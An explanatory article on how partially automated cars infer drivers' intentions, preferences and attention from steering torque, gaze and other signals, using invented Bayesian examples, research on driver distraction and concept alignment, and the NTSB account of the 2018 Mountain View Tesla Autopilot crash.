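# How driving automation misreads its driver's intentions, preferences and attention

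## What a car can learn from watching its driver

Driving automation means vehicle functions that steer, brake or accelerate for the driver, continuously or for a moment. For example, adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and a gap to the car ahead, and lane centring steers to keep the car between its lane markings. Most of the industry uses a classification from SAE, the American engineers' society, which sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (the person does everything) to 5 (the car can drive anywhere without a person). At Level 1, the car controls either steering or speed. At Level 2, also called partial automation, it controls both, but the driver must watch the road throughout and be ready to take over at any moment. Tesla's Autopilot, Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise are Level 2 systems.

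Drivers remain fully responsible even as the car does more of the steering. According to the UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a review of 59 studies, drivers in the UK are responsible and liable for a Level 2 vehicle at all times. International rules are similar. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), issued by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, governs the approval of "driver control assistance systems". CLEPA, the association of European car-parts suppliers, describes these as systems that assist with steering and speed while the driver stays fully responsible for monitoring the surroundings and the system.

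The law expects constant attention from a driver who has much less to do. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, call this a paradox, because passive monitoring reduces vigilance and slows reactions. Regulators have responded by requiring the car to monitor the driver. ERTICO's *New UN regulation paves the way* explains that the original UN rule required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and the system to check that they were looking at the road, with alarms after five seconds of looking away. In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed looser rules. The European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) reports that these would let a car overtake without the driver's explicit confirmation, hands-off on motorways and hands-on elsewhere. The car would then have less information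 about its driver, because it would get no confirmation before overtaking and, on motorways, no steady force on the wheel.

### Signals and inferences

A partially automated car can draw on roughly the following signals, though few cars use all of them:

- the position of the accelerator and brake pedals
- steering force, which a sensor measures as torque (twisting force) on the steering wheel or its column
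- the indicator
- the driver's gaze and head position, from a camera that faces the driver
- settings, such as the chosen speed or the gap to the car ahead
- takeovers, in which the driver resumes control of steering, speed or both, and overrides, in which a driver input cancels or outranks one action of the automation while other functions may stay on.

Designers mostly care about these signals as proxies for something that no sensor can measure. A torque sensor, for example, measures how much torque a driver applies, but not whether the driver is paying attention.

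Software may try to infer a driver's intention, preferences and condition. Intention is what the driver is trying to do now. Someone on a motorway who switches on the left indicator and looks over the left shoulder is probably about to change lane. Preferences are how the driver would like the car to drive in general. A driver who picks the longest following gap on every trip presumably likes a long gap. Condition is whether the driver is attentive, distracted, drowsy or incapacitated. For example, a driver whose eyelids keep drooping on the way home from a night shift may be drowsy.

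Researchers who predict a driver's intention usually mean only which manoeuvre the driver will make. The dataset behind *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction* (2025) has seven intention labels: going straight, turning left, turning right, changing lane to the left, changing lane to the right, slowing or stopping, and making a U-turn. *Mind2Drive* (2026), a study of predicting intentions from brain signals, points out that methods which infer intention from the vehicle's motion depend on when the movement starts, and so reveal little about what came before it. A glance or an indicator can come earlier, but drivers also glance at mirrors when they aren't about to turn or change lane.

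Gaze is the popular choice for judging a driver's condition, particularly distraction, because a camera can record it on real roads without touching the driver. *Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction* (2025) describes several measures. One counts glances at targets that the designers consider irrelevant to driving. Percent road centre is the share of gaze points that fall in an area around the middle of the road ahead. Gaze dispersion is the standard deviation of the gaze points, which shows how widely the eyes wander. All of these measures describe where the eyes point, but a driver can stare at the road while thinking about an argument at work.

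The same recording of a driver often has to support more than one inference. *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* (2026) lists distraction assessment, takeover-related assessment and the prediction of driving intentions among the uses of gaze data, and *Cross-Paradigm Evaluation of Gaze-Based Semantic Object Identification for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) adds the driver's trust in the automation. A two-second look at the right-hand mirror could be evidence of an intended lane change, good awareness of traffic, eyes off the road ahead, or distrust of the automation. Because the camera image is the same in each case, only the surrounding circumstances can favour one reading over another.

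### Commands and evidence

Software can treat a driver's action as a command or as evidence. When the action is a command, a fixed rule sets the car's response, whatever the driver had in mind. For example, pressing the brake switches off cruise control. Software that treats the action as evidence uses it to update an estimate about the driver, which may later change what the car does. Software commonly treats steering force as both.

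A simulator experiment by George and colleagues at Delft University of Technology compared two ways of sharing the steering between driver and automation. Twenty-four people drove a virtual car along a two-way rural road, overtaking slower traffic, while the automation held the speed at 50 km/h. In traded control, the steering passed wholly from one side to the other. As soon as the driver's torque exceeded 0.2 newton metres, the automation's authority over the steering fell to zero. It began to return only after the torque had stayed below that threshold for more than a second. On an ordinary steering wheel, 0.2 newton metres is about the pull of a 100-gram weight hung from the rim, so a very light force counted as a command. In haptic shared control, the driver and a motor turned the same wheel at the same time. Their torques added together, and the driver felt the motor's force only as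 a push or a pull.

The researchers then used the same forces to measure conflict between driver and car. They defined conflict as the negative of the product of the two torques, counted when the torques exceeded the 0.2 threshold. If the driver applies 1 newton metre to the left and the motor 2 to the right, the product is −2 and the conflict is 2. After each drive, participants rated from 1 to 10 whether the car had understood their intentions. More conflict went with lower ratings (slope −0.34, p = 0.001), which supports reading an opposing force as a sign that the driver intends a different path from the car's. But in shared control, more conflict also went with a stronger feeling of having sufficient control (slope 0.39, p = 0.01). A driver who overpowers the motor may feel both misunderstood and in control. The second result comes from an exploratory analysis without correction for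 multiple comparisons. The participants were all aged 23 to 36 and came from the university community, and the researchers regard the findings as preliminary.

Drivers can also give a command by accident. The Department for Transport cites work by Landry and colleagues in which drivers switched the system off without noticing, by turning the wheel slightly or bumping the cruise-control stalk. The software followed its rule correctly, but it left drivers responsible for steering while they believed the car was still doing it.

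Even a deliberate action does not show what caused it. *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction* gives the example of a model that predicts a left turn at an intersection without indicating whether a traffic signal, another vehicle or a pedestrian influenced the decision. A correct prediction may still be of little help, since a driver swerving around a pedestrian needs something different from the car than a driver following a route. The reason for pressing a pedal is no clearer. In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) quote a Tesla driver who kept a foot on the accelerator almost constantly, just to be able to override sudden braking.

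### False alarms and misses

When a car makes an inference about its driver, it can raise a false alarm by detecting a condition that is absent, as when it warns an attentive driver to pay attention. It can also miss a condition that is present, as when it doesn't warn a drowsy driver.

For a given sensor, lowering one usually raises the other. Suppose that software raises an alarm whenever the driver's eyes leave the road for longer than some limit. Attentive drivers sometimes look away for a long time, at a junction for instance, and distracted drivers sometimes look away only briefly, so no limit separates the two groups cleanly. Some invented numbers make this concrete:

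| Limit | Alarms in 100 distracted spells | Misses | False alarms in 100 attentive spells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 90 | 10 | 30 |
| 5 seconds | 60 | 40 | 5 |

Raising the limit from two seconds to five removes most of the false alarms but quadruples the misses. Reducing both requires better information, such as a sharper camera image or a second signal that separates the groups more widely.

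The share of alarms that are false also depends on how often drivers are distracted. If drivers in this example are attentive in 50 spells for every one in which they are distracted, the five-second limit produces 2.5 false alarms for every 0.6 correct ones. About four alarms in five are then false, even though the software wrongly flags only 5% of attentive spells. People stop heeding a warning that is usually wrong, so false alarms reduce safety as well as comfort. *Cross-Paradigm Evaluation of Gaze-Based Semantic Object Identification for Intelligent Vehicles* proposes reducing this alarm fatigue by warning about an approaching pedestrian only if the driver has not looked at the pedestrian. This approach relies on the assumption that drivers notice the pedestrians they look at.

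A car can also mistake an accidental movement for a command, or fail to act on a command the driver intends. If it takes little torque on the steering wheel to switch the automation off, a brush of the hand can do it, but if it takes a lot, the automation keeps steering against a driver who means to take over.

### The tracking condition

Counting a car's errors requires a standard for what it should have done. One possible standard comes from the philosophy of responsibility. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) began with lethal autonomous weapons and asked what it takes for people to remain in control of, and answerable for, a machine that acts without their constant input. They set two conditions, arguing that it isn't enough for a person to be present or to have a button to press. The tracing condition is that what the system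 does can be traced back to at least one responsible human. The tracking condition is that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts in its environment.

*Meaningful human control* (2021) says that a system's performance should track people's reasons as the mercury in a thermometer tracks the temperature of the room. Mercury does this without representing temperature. Similarly, a car can track a driver's reasons without a model of the driver's mind, and an ordinary brake pedal is a fairly good example of this.

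Suryana and colleagues apply the condition to partial automation and distinguish four kinds of reason. Moral reasons include respecting traffic regulations. Strategic reasons concern the whole trip, such as going home. Tactical reasons concern a manoeuvre, such as overtaking, and operational reasons concern the immediate handling of the car, such as steering. They write that if a driver has a tactical reason to change lanes smoothly, the car should change lanes in a way that driver considers smooth.

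A driver can have all four kinds of reason at once, and they can conflict. Someone driving home (strategic) overtakes a lorry (tactical) by steering left (operational) without breaking the speed limit (moral). If the car overtakes at an illegal speed, it responds to the first three reasons but not the moral one. A tired driver who lets go of the wheel has an operational reason to stop steering and a strategic reason to arrive alive. A car that responds only to the driver's hands acts on the first reason and against the second.

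The people whose reasons a car should track may include lawmakers and other road users, so tracking is not the same as obeying the driver. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* goes further and argues that a system must track normative reasons, meaning considerations that really do count in favour of an action, and that a tracking condition based on the wrong kind of reasons is morally problematic. On that view, even a perfect reading of what a driver wants would not settle what the car should do. The car would still need to read the driver's wishes correctly in most ordinary cases, where wanting a longer gap or a gentler lane change is reason enough for the car to provide it.

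### Misuse and disuse

Drivers adapt to a car that matches them poorly, usually through misuse or disuse. Misuse means relying on the automation too much or using it where it should not be used. Disuse means rejecting it, either by switching it off or by never switching it on. The Department for Transport links misuse to too much trust and disuse to too little. The aim in both cases is calibration, which means trust that fits what the system can do.

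There is more evidence of misuse. In a naturalistic study that the reviewers cite, drivers with experience of Level 2 systems were nearly twice as likely to take up a secondary task with the system active as when driving manually. In another, misuse played a part in nearly 60% of safety-critical events. Much of this misuse seems to come from misunderstanding what the systems can do. In one survey of more than 700 people, only 9% knew that Autopilot could not accurately detect pedestrians at night. In a different study, some drivers expected their cars to handle blurred lane markings and sharp curves, which the systems were not designed for.

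Disuse leaves less data, since a system records little while it is off. The reviewers describe a possible loop in which sceptical drivers avoid the automation, never have the good experiences that might build trust, and avoid it further. Needless warnings and unwanted steering could plausibly start such a loop. Disuse is also hard for the car's software to interpret, because a driver who switches lane centring off may dislike it or may have reached a road where it works badly.

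### Misreading the driver and misreading the road

Driving automation can misread the road as well as its driver. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a fatal crash in 2016 in which the system classified a large white truck as a piece of the sky. That error needs a different remedy from a warning given to an attentive driver, because a better cabin camera does not help software recognise a truck.

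In practice the two errors often occur together, and a driver's action may be the best available evidence about the road, as when someone looks up from the touchscreen because the lane markings have faded. In every automated drive of the Delft experiment, the researchers programmed a silent failure, an error that the automation neither detects nor announces. The car headed for a motorcyclist, and only the driver's steering could prevent the collision. In shared control the driver had to steer against the motor, which kept pulling towards its pre-recorded path. The driver's force on the wheel was evidence of the motorcyclist, but it could only move the car, not correct the plan, because the path did not depend on anything the driver did.

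## Faded lane markings and a driver using the touchscreen

A driver on a dual carriageway has lane centring and cruise control on and is scrolling through podcasts on the touchscreen. The car reaches an older stretch where traffic has worn the white lines down to patches. The driver notices, looks up and watches the road. A cabin camera detects the driver's gaze moving from the screen to the windscreen, and the software infers that the driver wants to take over or dislikes the automation. But the driver looked up because of the worn lines and is happy for the car to keep steering.

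This example is invented. The driver might also have made the same glance because they had found the podcast, noticed brake lights ahead, or looked at the screen for as long as felt comfortable.

The harm depends on what the software does next. If it hands back the steering, the driver has to steer without having asked to, on a stretch with poor lane markings. If it stores the glance in a profile of the driver, the harm comes more slowly, because the car may start to offer lane centring less often to someone who likes it.

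### Two estimates from one glance

Bayes' rule shows how much the road matters. The rule gives the probability of a cause once some evidence is in. It needs the probability of the cause beforehand (the prior) and the probability of the evidence with and without that cause:

P(wants to take over | looks up) = P(looks up | wants to take over) × P(wants to take over) / P(looks up)

The numbers in this example are invented. A driver using the touchscreen has a 0.1 probability of wanting to take over. A driver who wants to take over looks up with probability 0.9. A driver who doesn't looks up with probability 0.1 where the lane markings are clear and 0.7 where they are faded.

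A glance-only system ignores the markings and uses 0.1 on every road. Its estimate after the driver looks up is

0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5.

A road-aware system uses 0.7 on the faded stretch and gets

0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.72 = 0.125.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 drivers on the faded stretch, 100 want to take over, and 90 of them look up. Of the 900 who don't want to take over, 630 also look up. So 720 drivers look up, and only one in eight of them wants to take over.

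Suppose each system starts to hand back the steering whenever its estimate exceeds 0.4. The glance-only system does this to all 720 drivers, 630 of whom don't want to take over. The road-aware system does nothing, so the 90 who do want to take over have to do so without help, as they would in a car without such software. On clear markings, both systems estimate 0.5, so both start to hand back the steering and are wrong half the time.

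A threshold of 0.4 implies that an unwanted handover does two-thirds as much harm as missing a real wish for one. This is because the system should act when the probability that the driver wants a handover, multiplied by the harm of missing that wish, exceeds the probability that the driver doesn't want one, multiplied by the harm of an unwanted handover. Two-thirds seems too low for a road with worn lines and a driver who was looking at a screen a second ago. With a threshold of 0.6, the glance-only system would make the same misjudgement about the driver but would not act on it.

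The example also assumes that faded markings don't make drivers want to take over more, which is doubtful because some drivers distrust lane centring on bad roads. If the prior rose from 0.1 to 0.3 on faded stretches, the road-aware estimate would be 0.36, and the estimate would reach the threshold at a prior of about 0.34. A designer therefore has to ask how often the road makes contented drivers look up and how often it makes drivers discontented.

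Errors grow if the software combines glances, as it would when building a profile. Each glance multiplies the glance-only system's odds by nine (0.9 divided by 0.1), so two glances raise its estimate from 0.1 to 0.9. Two glances on faded markings raise the road-aware estimate only to about 0.16. Even that is probably too high, since the same worn paint may have caused both glances, and they shouldn't count as separate evidence.

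### Do drivers look up when the road gets harder?

The example depends on the invented gap between 0.1 and 0.7, so it applies to real drivers only if they look away less when driving is more demanding. Much of the evidence suggests that they do, though the measured effects are smaller than that gap.

In *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (2022), Ebel, Berger and colleagues analysed 10,139 spells of touchscreen use from 2,755 trips. The data came from more than 100 cars in Mercedes-Benz's internal test fleet, which employees also drove for leisure. A camera behind the steering wheel recorded when the driver looked at the screen. The researchers modelled how glances varied with speed, curves and the level of automation. The table compares several conditions with manual driving on a straight road at up to 50 km/h, changing one thing at a time.

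| Condition | Mean glance at the screen | Odds of a glance over 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 100 km/h | 7% shorter | 0.70 times |
| Over 100 km/h | 10% shorter | 0.58 times |
| Curve | 5% shorter | 0.64 times |
| Cruise control and lane centring on | 17% longer | 2.7 times |

Drivers in this study adjusted to the road, but automation had a larger effect in the opposite direction. Averaged over all conditions, glances were 20% longer with cruise control and lane centring on than in manual driving. Drivers were also more willing to start fiddly tasks. Their odds of using an on-screen list were 1.6 times as high as in manual driving, and their odds of using a map were 2.3 times as high.

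The automation also seems to have changed which roads felt demanding. In curves above 100 km/h, drivers with lane centring on looked at the screen 47% longer on average than drivers with cruise control alone, who had to steer for themselves. Curves demand much less of a driver who isn't steering. Faded markings make lane centring harder for the system, but a person can often still see where the lane goes. The driver in the example looks up only after noticing the worn lines and suspecting that the car may struggle with them.

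Ebel and colleagues can't say how often that happens. They discarded every spell in which the level of automation changed, including when the car lost the lane markings, because they couldn't assign them to one level. That made sense for their question, but it removed some of the moments most like this example. Their drivers were also employees with special licences, and some combinations of speed, curve and automation had only 30 to 50 spells.

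Other studies also suggest that drivers adjust their attention to driving conditions. *Drivers' Attention Strategies before Eyes-off-Road in Different Traffic Scenarios* describes an experiment on three simulated roads in which researchers blocked the forward view for different lengths of time. When the blockages were longer, there were fewer of them in demanding traffic, which the researchers took as a sign that drivers anticipated the difficulty and gathered more information first. *On the Forces of Driver Distraction* (2023) cites Tivesten and Dozza's finding that glance duration varied with speed when drivers used a phone. For automated driving, the review *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) cites three studies in which drivers were less distracted when traffic or visibility got worse.

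Studies don't fully agree on whether drivers adapt their secondary tasks to the demands of the road. Ebel and colleagues describe work by Horrey and Lesch, whose drivers knew very well which traffic situations were demanding but mostly didn't time their secondary tasks to avoid them. In work by Carsten and colleagues, drivers dropped easy tasks as the road got harder but continued the more demanding ones. A driver halfway through a long list of podcasts might likewise keep scrolling and miss the faded lane markings.

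Researchers sometimes draw the same inference as the software in the example. *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019) uses the share of time that drivers spend looking at the road as a behavioural measure of trust, alongside a questionnaire. *Vehicle Automation Field Test* (2020), which measured gaze during automated driving on real roads, concludes that in more challenging conditions participants cared less about their secondary task and trusted the system less. That may be right, and the Department for Transport also found that trust in driver assistance varied with driving conditions. But a driver whose trust hadn't changed would also look up more on a harder road. One way to separate the two explanations is to have the same people drive the same roads manually. If their time looking at the road increases just as much on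 the hard stretch without automation, the road is enough to explain the change.

### When the car asked for the glance

In another version of the example, the car itself causes the glance. The forward camera stops detecting the lane lines, and the software sounds a chime and prompts the driver to watch the road. The driver looks up and puts both hands on the wheel. The software then records that this driver tends to look up and take hold of the wheel while lane centring is on, and classifies that as a preference for driving manually.

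Almost everyone looks up at a chime, whatever they think of the automation. Suppose that after a prompt, 98% of drivers who want to take over look up, as do 95% of those who don't (these numbers are also invented). With the same prior of 0.1, looking up raises the estimated probability that the driver wants to take over only to 0.098 / (0.098 + 0.855), or about 0.103. If the software doesn't account for its prompt and treats the glance as spontaneous, the estimate is 0.5.

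This mistake is less excusable than ignoring the road, because reading lane markings takes a good camera and decent light, whereas software can record exactly when it sounded its own chime. Such prompts are also common. Under the international rules, hands-off warnings escalate until the system disengages, according to a report on driver attentiveness written for the Department for Transport. A driver who grips the wheel after one warning may only want to stop the next one.

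The software can also create a feedback loop if it ignores the effect of its own prompts on the driver. Suppose it responds to its mistaken estimate by asking for attention sooner. The driver then looks up more often, and the software mistakes this for further evidence of dislike, adds it to the driver's profile, and prompts even sooner.

Melman, Beckers and Abbink (2020), in *Mitigating undesirable emergent behavior arising between driver and semi-automated vehicle*, describe a feedback loop in which a driver who feels supported takes more risks, the car responds with more support, and the automation gradually replaces the driver. They also report that drivers began to speed when a lane-keeping system guided them with forces on the steering wheel. When the researchers reduced the guidance above the speed limit, drivers settled at around the limit. Software that had learned a preferred speed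 from the guided drives would have inferred a preference for speeding that the guidance had helped to create. The paper is a short position statement that draws on the group's earlier experiments, and it doesn't test a car that learns from its own driver. Still, the speeding result shows that assistance partly shapes a driver's habits in an assisted car.

A prompted driver can still reveal a preference through behaviour that the prompt doesn't explain. A driver who looks up at the chime and goes back to the podcasts once the lines return probably has no complaint about lane centring, but one who switches it off and leaves it off for the next 20 kilometres of fresh lane markings may well have one. Software could therefore distinguish prompted glances from unprompted ones. Researchers already take similar care. *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*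 compares off-road glances in the 30 seconds before a request to take over with those in 30 seconds of manual driving. It also checks whether attention to the road changed over four successive requests, in case the drivers were adapting to the procedure.

### Concept alignment

The touchscreen example is a case of a more general problem that Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) formalize in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*. They argue that an observer can't infer people's values from their actions without also inferring how they understand their situation. In their opening example, someone is standing in a bike lane. An observer who assumes this person knows what a bike lane is might conclude that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle.

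The paper works within inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring what a person values from the choices they are seen to make. In the standard version, an observer watches a path ζ and asks which rewards R would make that path a sensible one:

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) × P(R)

To compute P(ζ | R), the observer normally assumes that the person plans with a correct picture of how actions lead to outcomes, written T. Rane and colleagues replace it with a "construal", T̃, the simplified picture that the person is actually using. The observer then has to infer both together:

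P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

They also show that if an observer assumes T when the person is using T̃, the resulting gap in performance is at most γ × |R|max / (1 − γ)² times the largest difference between T and T̃. Here |R|max is the largest possible reward, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the future. The factor in front of |R|max is 90 at γ = 0.9 and 9,900 at γ = 0.99. So when the future matters a lot, even a small misunderstanding can allow a very large loss, though the actual loss may be far below this limit.

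The researchers use an example to show that the loss can occur. Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. She doesn't realise it's unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows it's unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

The simulations represent this story with mazes. Dark blue squares are walls, and light blue squares, called notches, are gaps that a person can walk through. Each simulated walker prefers either a pink or a yellow goal and either does or doesn't understand notches, giving four scenarios, each run in three mazes. In the hardest scenario, the walker prefers pink but doesn't understand notches, and so reaches pink in only one of the three mazes. A model that infers only rewards inferred with confidence that the walker preferred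 yellow, while a model that infers rewards and construals together correctly inferred a preference for pink.

The researchers then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked whether each walker understood notches and preferred pink. In the three easier scenarios, 98% or 99% of participants identified the preferred goal. In the hardest one, 70% did, well above chance. Participants' answers correlated more closely with the joint model (0.97) than with the reward-only model (0.76).

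This support is weaker than it sounds. Judging by the p-values, each correlation rests on just four points, one per scenario. Participants also read in the instructions that notches are hard to see and that a goal may seem inaccessible to someone who isn't paying attention to them. The experiment therefore shows that people can use this kind of explanation once someone has suggested it, but it is less informative about whether they would think of it themselves, which is the harder part for a car's software too. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that they knew in advance which feature people might overlook, and that real settings have countless more.

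One of their practical cases is a driver who starts to change lane without having seen a car in the blind spot. They write that the automatic braking system shouldn't interpret this as a desire to ram the other car. The driver wants to change lane and doesn't know the car is there. Software that considered what the driver believes when inferring what they want could respect the wish to change lane and still warn about the car.

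In the touchscreen example, the driver's picture of the road includes the worn lane lines, but the glance-only system's picture doesn't. This is the reverse of the blind-spot case, where the car has information that the driver needs. The mathematics is the same in both cases, because the error depends on how far apart the two pictures are, whichever is incomplete. The right response is different, however, because here the car needs information that the driver has.

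### When the driver has the better view

So far the remedy has been to give the software more context. In theory, a reasoner with correct probabilities can't expect to do worse by taking in information that takes no effort to get, but the software's information about the road may be wrong or may leave out what the driver has noticed.

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on both sides in *Silence Is Not Assurance*. They studied lane keeping assist, which helps keep a car in its lane, over 39,800 seconds of real driving in 13 Toyota (including Lexus), Hyundai and Honda models. These cars show the driver whether they detect the lane markings. The researchers compared that display with the confidence of a separate camera system viewing the same road and with the driver's steering force.

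In one of their results, when the car displayed that it detected the lane but the separate camera system had low confidence, a hard steering input followed within three seconds 27% of the time, against 6% when both systems detected the lane. Once the researchers allowed for how sharply the road required the car to turn, the ratio between the two situations fell to 0.89 (confidence interval 0.62 to 1.27), so no clear difference remained. Without that context, the drivers could have been mistaken for noticing the car's trouble and stepping in, when they were steering as the road required.

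Their other results show how poor the context can be. They used a statistical model that estimates the accuracy of several imperfect signals from how often they agree, without knowing the truth in any given second. By that estimate, the display reported only 47% of the seconds in which the markings were hard to perceive. Honda's figure was 79%, while Toyota's and Hyundai's were below 50%. Toyota's display reported lost markings less often on faded lines (21% of seconds) than on clear ones (31%), though the difference was only borderline statistically significant. These estimates depend heavily on the separate camera system, which can also make mistakes, and the data come from difficult drives. The display may also be less detailed than the information the car's software has internally.

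If the road-aware system relied on such a display, it would often be no better than the glance-only system. Whenever the display wrongly showed clear lines, the software would put the chance that a contented driver looks up at 0.1 instead of 0.7, and would again estimate a 0.5 chance that the driver wants to take over. A more careful design would allow for the display's errors. Yang and colleagues estimate that about 8% of the seconds marked "detected" were in fact degraded. If degraded means faded, the chance that a contented driver looks up while the display shows "detected" is 0.92 × 0.1 + 0.08 × 0.7, or 0.148. The estimate that the driver wants to take over then falls from 0.5 to 0.40, a modest improvement that leaves it right at the system's threshold.

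If the software infers the driver's wish and the state of the road together, as Rane and colleagues recommend for rewards and construals, the glance also counts as evidence about the road. With these numbers, the probability that the markings are faded rises from 8% before the driver looks up to 26% afterwards. The glance is a rather noisy signal, but the software can respond to it by checking its camera image again before it decides anything about the driver.

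This works only for possibilities that the software considers. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) quotes users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta, who had to supervise the car as it drove through towns. Several cancelled the automation because it steered into bike lanes, bus lanes or parking lanes. One had a bus lane on the way to work and said that the car tried to enter it every time. The lines there may have been clear, but the lane was for buses, and the driver wanted the software to be able to read the words "bus lane". Software that considered only whether the lines were visible would find no problem with the road and attribute the cancellation to the driver's preferences.

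Lane markings can also be clear but wrong. Jalopnik's *Mispainted Yellow Line On I-95 Fools Driver Assistance Systems* reports on a stretch of motorway in Jacksonville, Florida, where a yellow line like those that normally mark the edge of the road ran down the middle. Drivers had to steer against their cars' driver assistance to stay in lane. A road-aware system would have registered a bright, continuous line and correctly inferred, each time a driver resisted, that the driver wanted to take over. But a profile that recorded a general dislike of lane centring would have been wrong.

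Context can even hide a real warning. On a worn stretch, the road-aware system gives glances little weight because even contented drivers are likely to look up there. If a driver looks up because of a tyre lying in the lane, the software may attribute the glance to the faded markings and miss the tyre. One remedy is to reserve some probability for causes that the software hasn't detected. Suppose that on a road with clear markings there is a 5% chance of a problem that only the driver has noticed, and that drivers look up at such a problem nine times in ten. If the other invented numbers stay the same and the remaining 85% of drivers are contented, a glance raises the chance of an undetected problem from 5% to about 20%.

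A one-in-five chance is too low to justify handing over the steering, but it may justify milder precautions, such as easing off the accelerator, leaving a longer gap and adding nothing to the driver's profile. Melman and colleagues recommend haptic shared control for as long as drivers remain responsible, because it makes a disagreement with the car easy to notice and correct. Asking the driver would be more direct, but the driver would have to look away from the road again to read a question on the touchscreen.

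## The Mountain View crash and steering force as a sign of attention

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X using Autopilot left its lane beside a worn white line on a motorway in Mountain View, California, and crashed at the end of a concrete barrier. The driver, who probably didn't look up when the lane markings faded, died of his injuries. Autopilot estimated his attention from the force of his hands on the steering wheel, and it gave him no warning in the last 15 minutes of the drive.

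The fullest account is *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that looks for the probable causes of accidents but doesn't assign blame.

### The last six seconds

The driver was a 38-year-old software engineer who passed this junction several times a week on his way to work. Autopilot had been on for almost 19 minutes. He had set the cruise control to 75 mph (121 km/h), 10 mph above the speed limit, with the shortest available following gap. The car was travelling behind another at about 64 mph.

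At the junction, the lane to his left split off towards another motorway. A gore, a paved triangle about 190 metres long where vehicles aren't supposed to drive, separated that lane from his. It had a white line along each side. The left line was clear, but the right one, which also marked the edge of the driver's lane, had faded along the first half of the gore. The area between the lines had no stripes or chevrons. A crash cushion, which crumples to slow a car down, stood at the far end in front of the concrete barrier.

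The car's log covers the final approach:

| Seconds before impact | Distance to the crash cushion | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 | 171 m | 64 mph | Autopilot steers left, towards the gore |
| 4.9 | 142 m | 63 mph | The wheel is almost straight again |
| 3.9 | 114 m | 62 mph | The car is roughly centred in the gore, no longer detects a car ahead and starts to speed up |
| 1.9 | 58 m | 65 mph | The car is still accelerating |
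| 0 | 0 m | 71 mph | Impact |

The car accelerated because its cruise control, detecting no vehicle ahead, returned to the speed the driver had set, as it normally would. The collision warning and automatic emergency braking did not activate because Tesla had designed them to recognise vehicles, not crash cushions.

Investigators couldn't establish exactly why the car steered left. Tesla's engineers suspected that the software had briefly lost its prediction of the lane, or had picked up the stronger line on the far side of the gore, or both. The car's path fits that explanation, since it settled midway between two white lines, as it would in a lane. The sun was also shining towards the camera from slightly to the left, and investigators judged the glare minor for a human eye but couldn't determine its effect on the camera. Nine days before the crash, Tesla had released an update meant to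 improve the recognition of faded markings, but all 13 attempts to send it to this car failed because of a poor connection. The NTSB doesn't know whether Tesla's later software would have prevented the crash.

Human drivers had also hit the crash cushion at this junction, at least five times in the previous three years. One of them had crushed it 11 days before the Tesla crash, and nobody had repaired it. The NTSB concluded that the Tesla driver would most likely have survived if the cushion had been working.

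He didn't brake or steer, although he had a clear view of the barrier. His phone's logs show that a strategy game was the frontmost app when the car crashed, and the phone's data use over the previous 11 and a half minutes was consistent with online play. The logs don't show whether he was holding the phone, and his wife told investigators that he never played while driving. The NTSB concluded that the game had most likely distracted him.

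The driver knew that Autopilot had problems here. On 19 March he texted a friend that it had "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". The car's log shows that Autopilot steered left that day and on 27 February, apparently at the same place. The log contains no GPS positions, so investigators inferred the location from his daily routine. Both times, he steered back within two seconds, and the sensor registered his hands on the wheel. Each correction was evidence that the software misread this stretch of road, but on 23 March the car steered left there again.

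In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB said that Autopilot steered the car into the gore because of the system's limitations, and that the driver didn't respond because he was distracted and relied on Autopilot too much. It said ineffective monitoring of the driver contributed to the crash by making it easier for him to become complacent.

### From steering force to attention

Autopilot's software in March 2018 went from a force on the wheel to a warning in these steps:

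1. A sensor measured the torque that the driver applied to the steering wheel.
2. If the driver turned the wheel very lightly, without enough force to take over the steering, the software registered hands on the wheel.
3. If the software detected no such torque, a timer ran. Certain other driver inputs also counted as engagement.
4. When the timer reached its limit, a white light flashed on the instrument panel and a message asked the driver to apply light force to the wheel. If that didn't work, a first audible warning followed after 15 seconds and a second one 10 seconds later.
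5. After another five seconds, the car sounded a continuous chime, switched on its hazard lights and slowed to a stop in its lane.

The time limit depended on factors including speed, road type and whether there was a vehicle ahead. It was three minutes for a car following another vehicle on a divided highway at more than 45 mph. A car travelling at 64 mph covers about 3 miles in that time.

The procedure relies on three guesses: that torque on the steering wheel means the driver's hands are on it, that a driver with hands on the wheel is watching the road, and that a driver watching the road is also thinking about it. Each guess is usually reasonable, but any of them can be wrong.

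Hands can rest on the wheel without producing torque. Tesla told the NTSB that the weight of the hands is often enough to register, but that the system sometimes misses a light touch. A driver who is watching the road with a relaxed grip can therefore get a false alarm and have to tug at the wheel to show that their hands are already on it.

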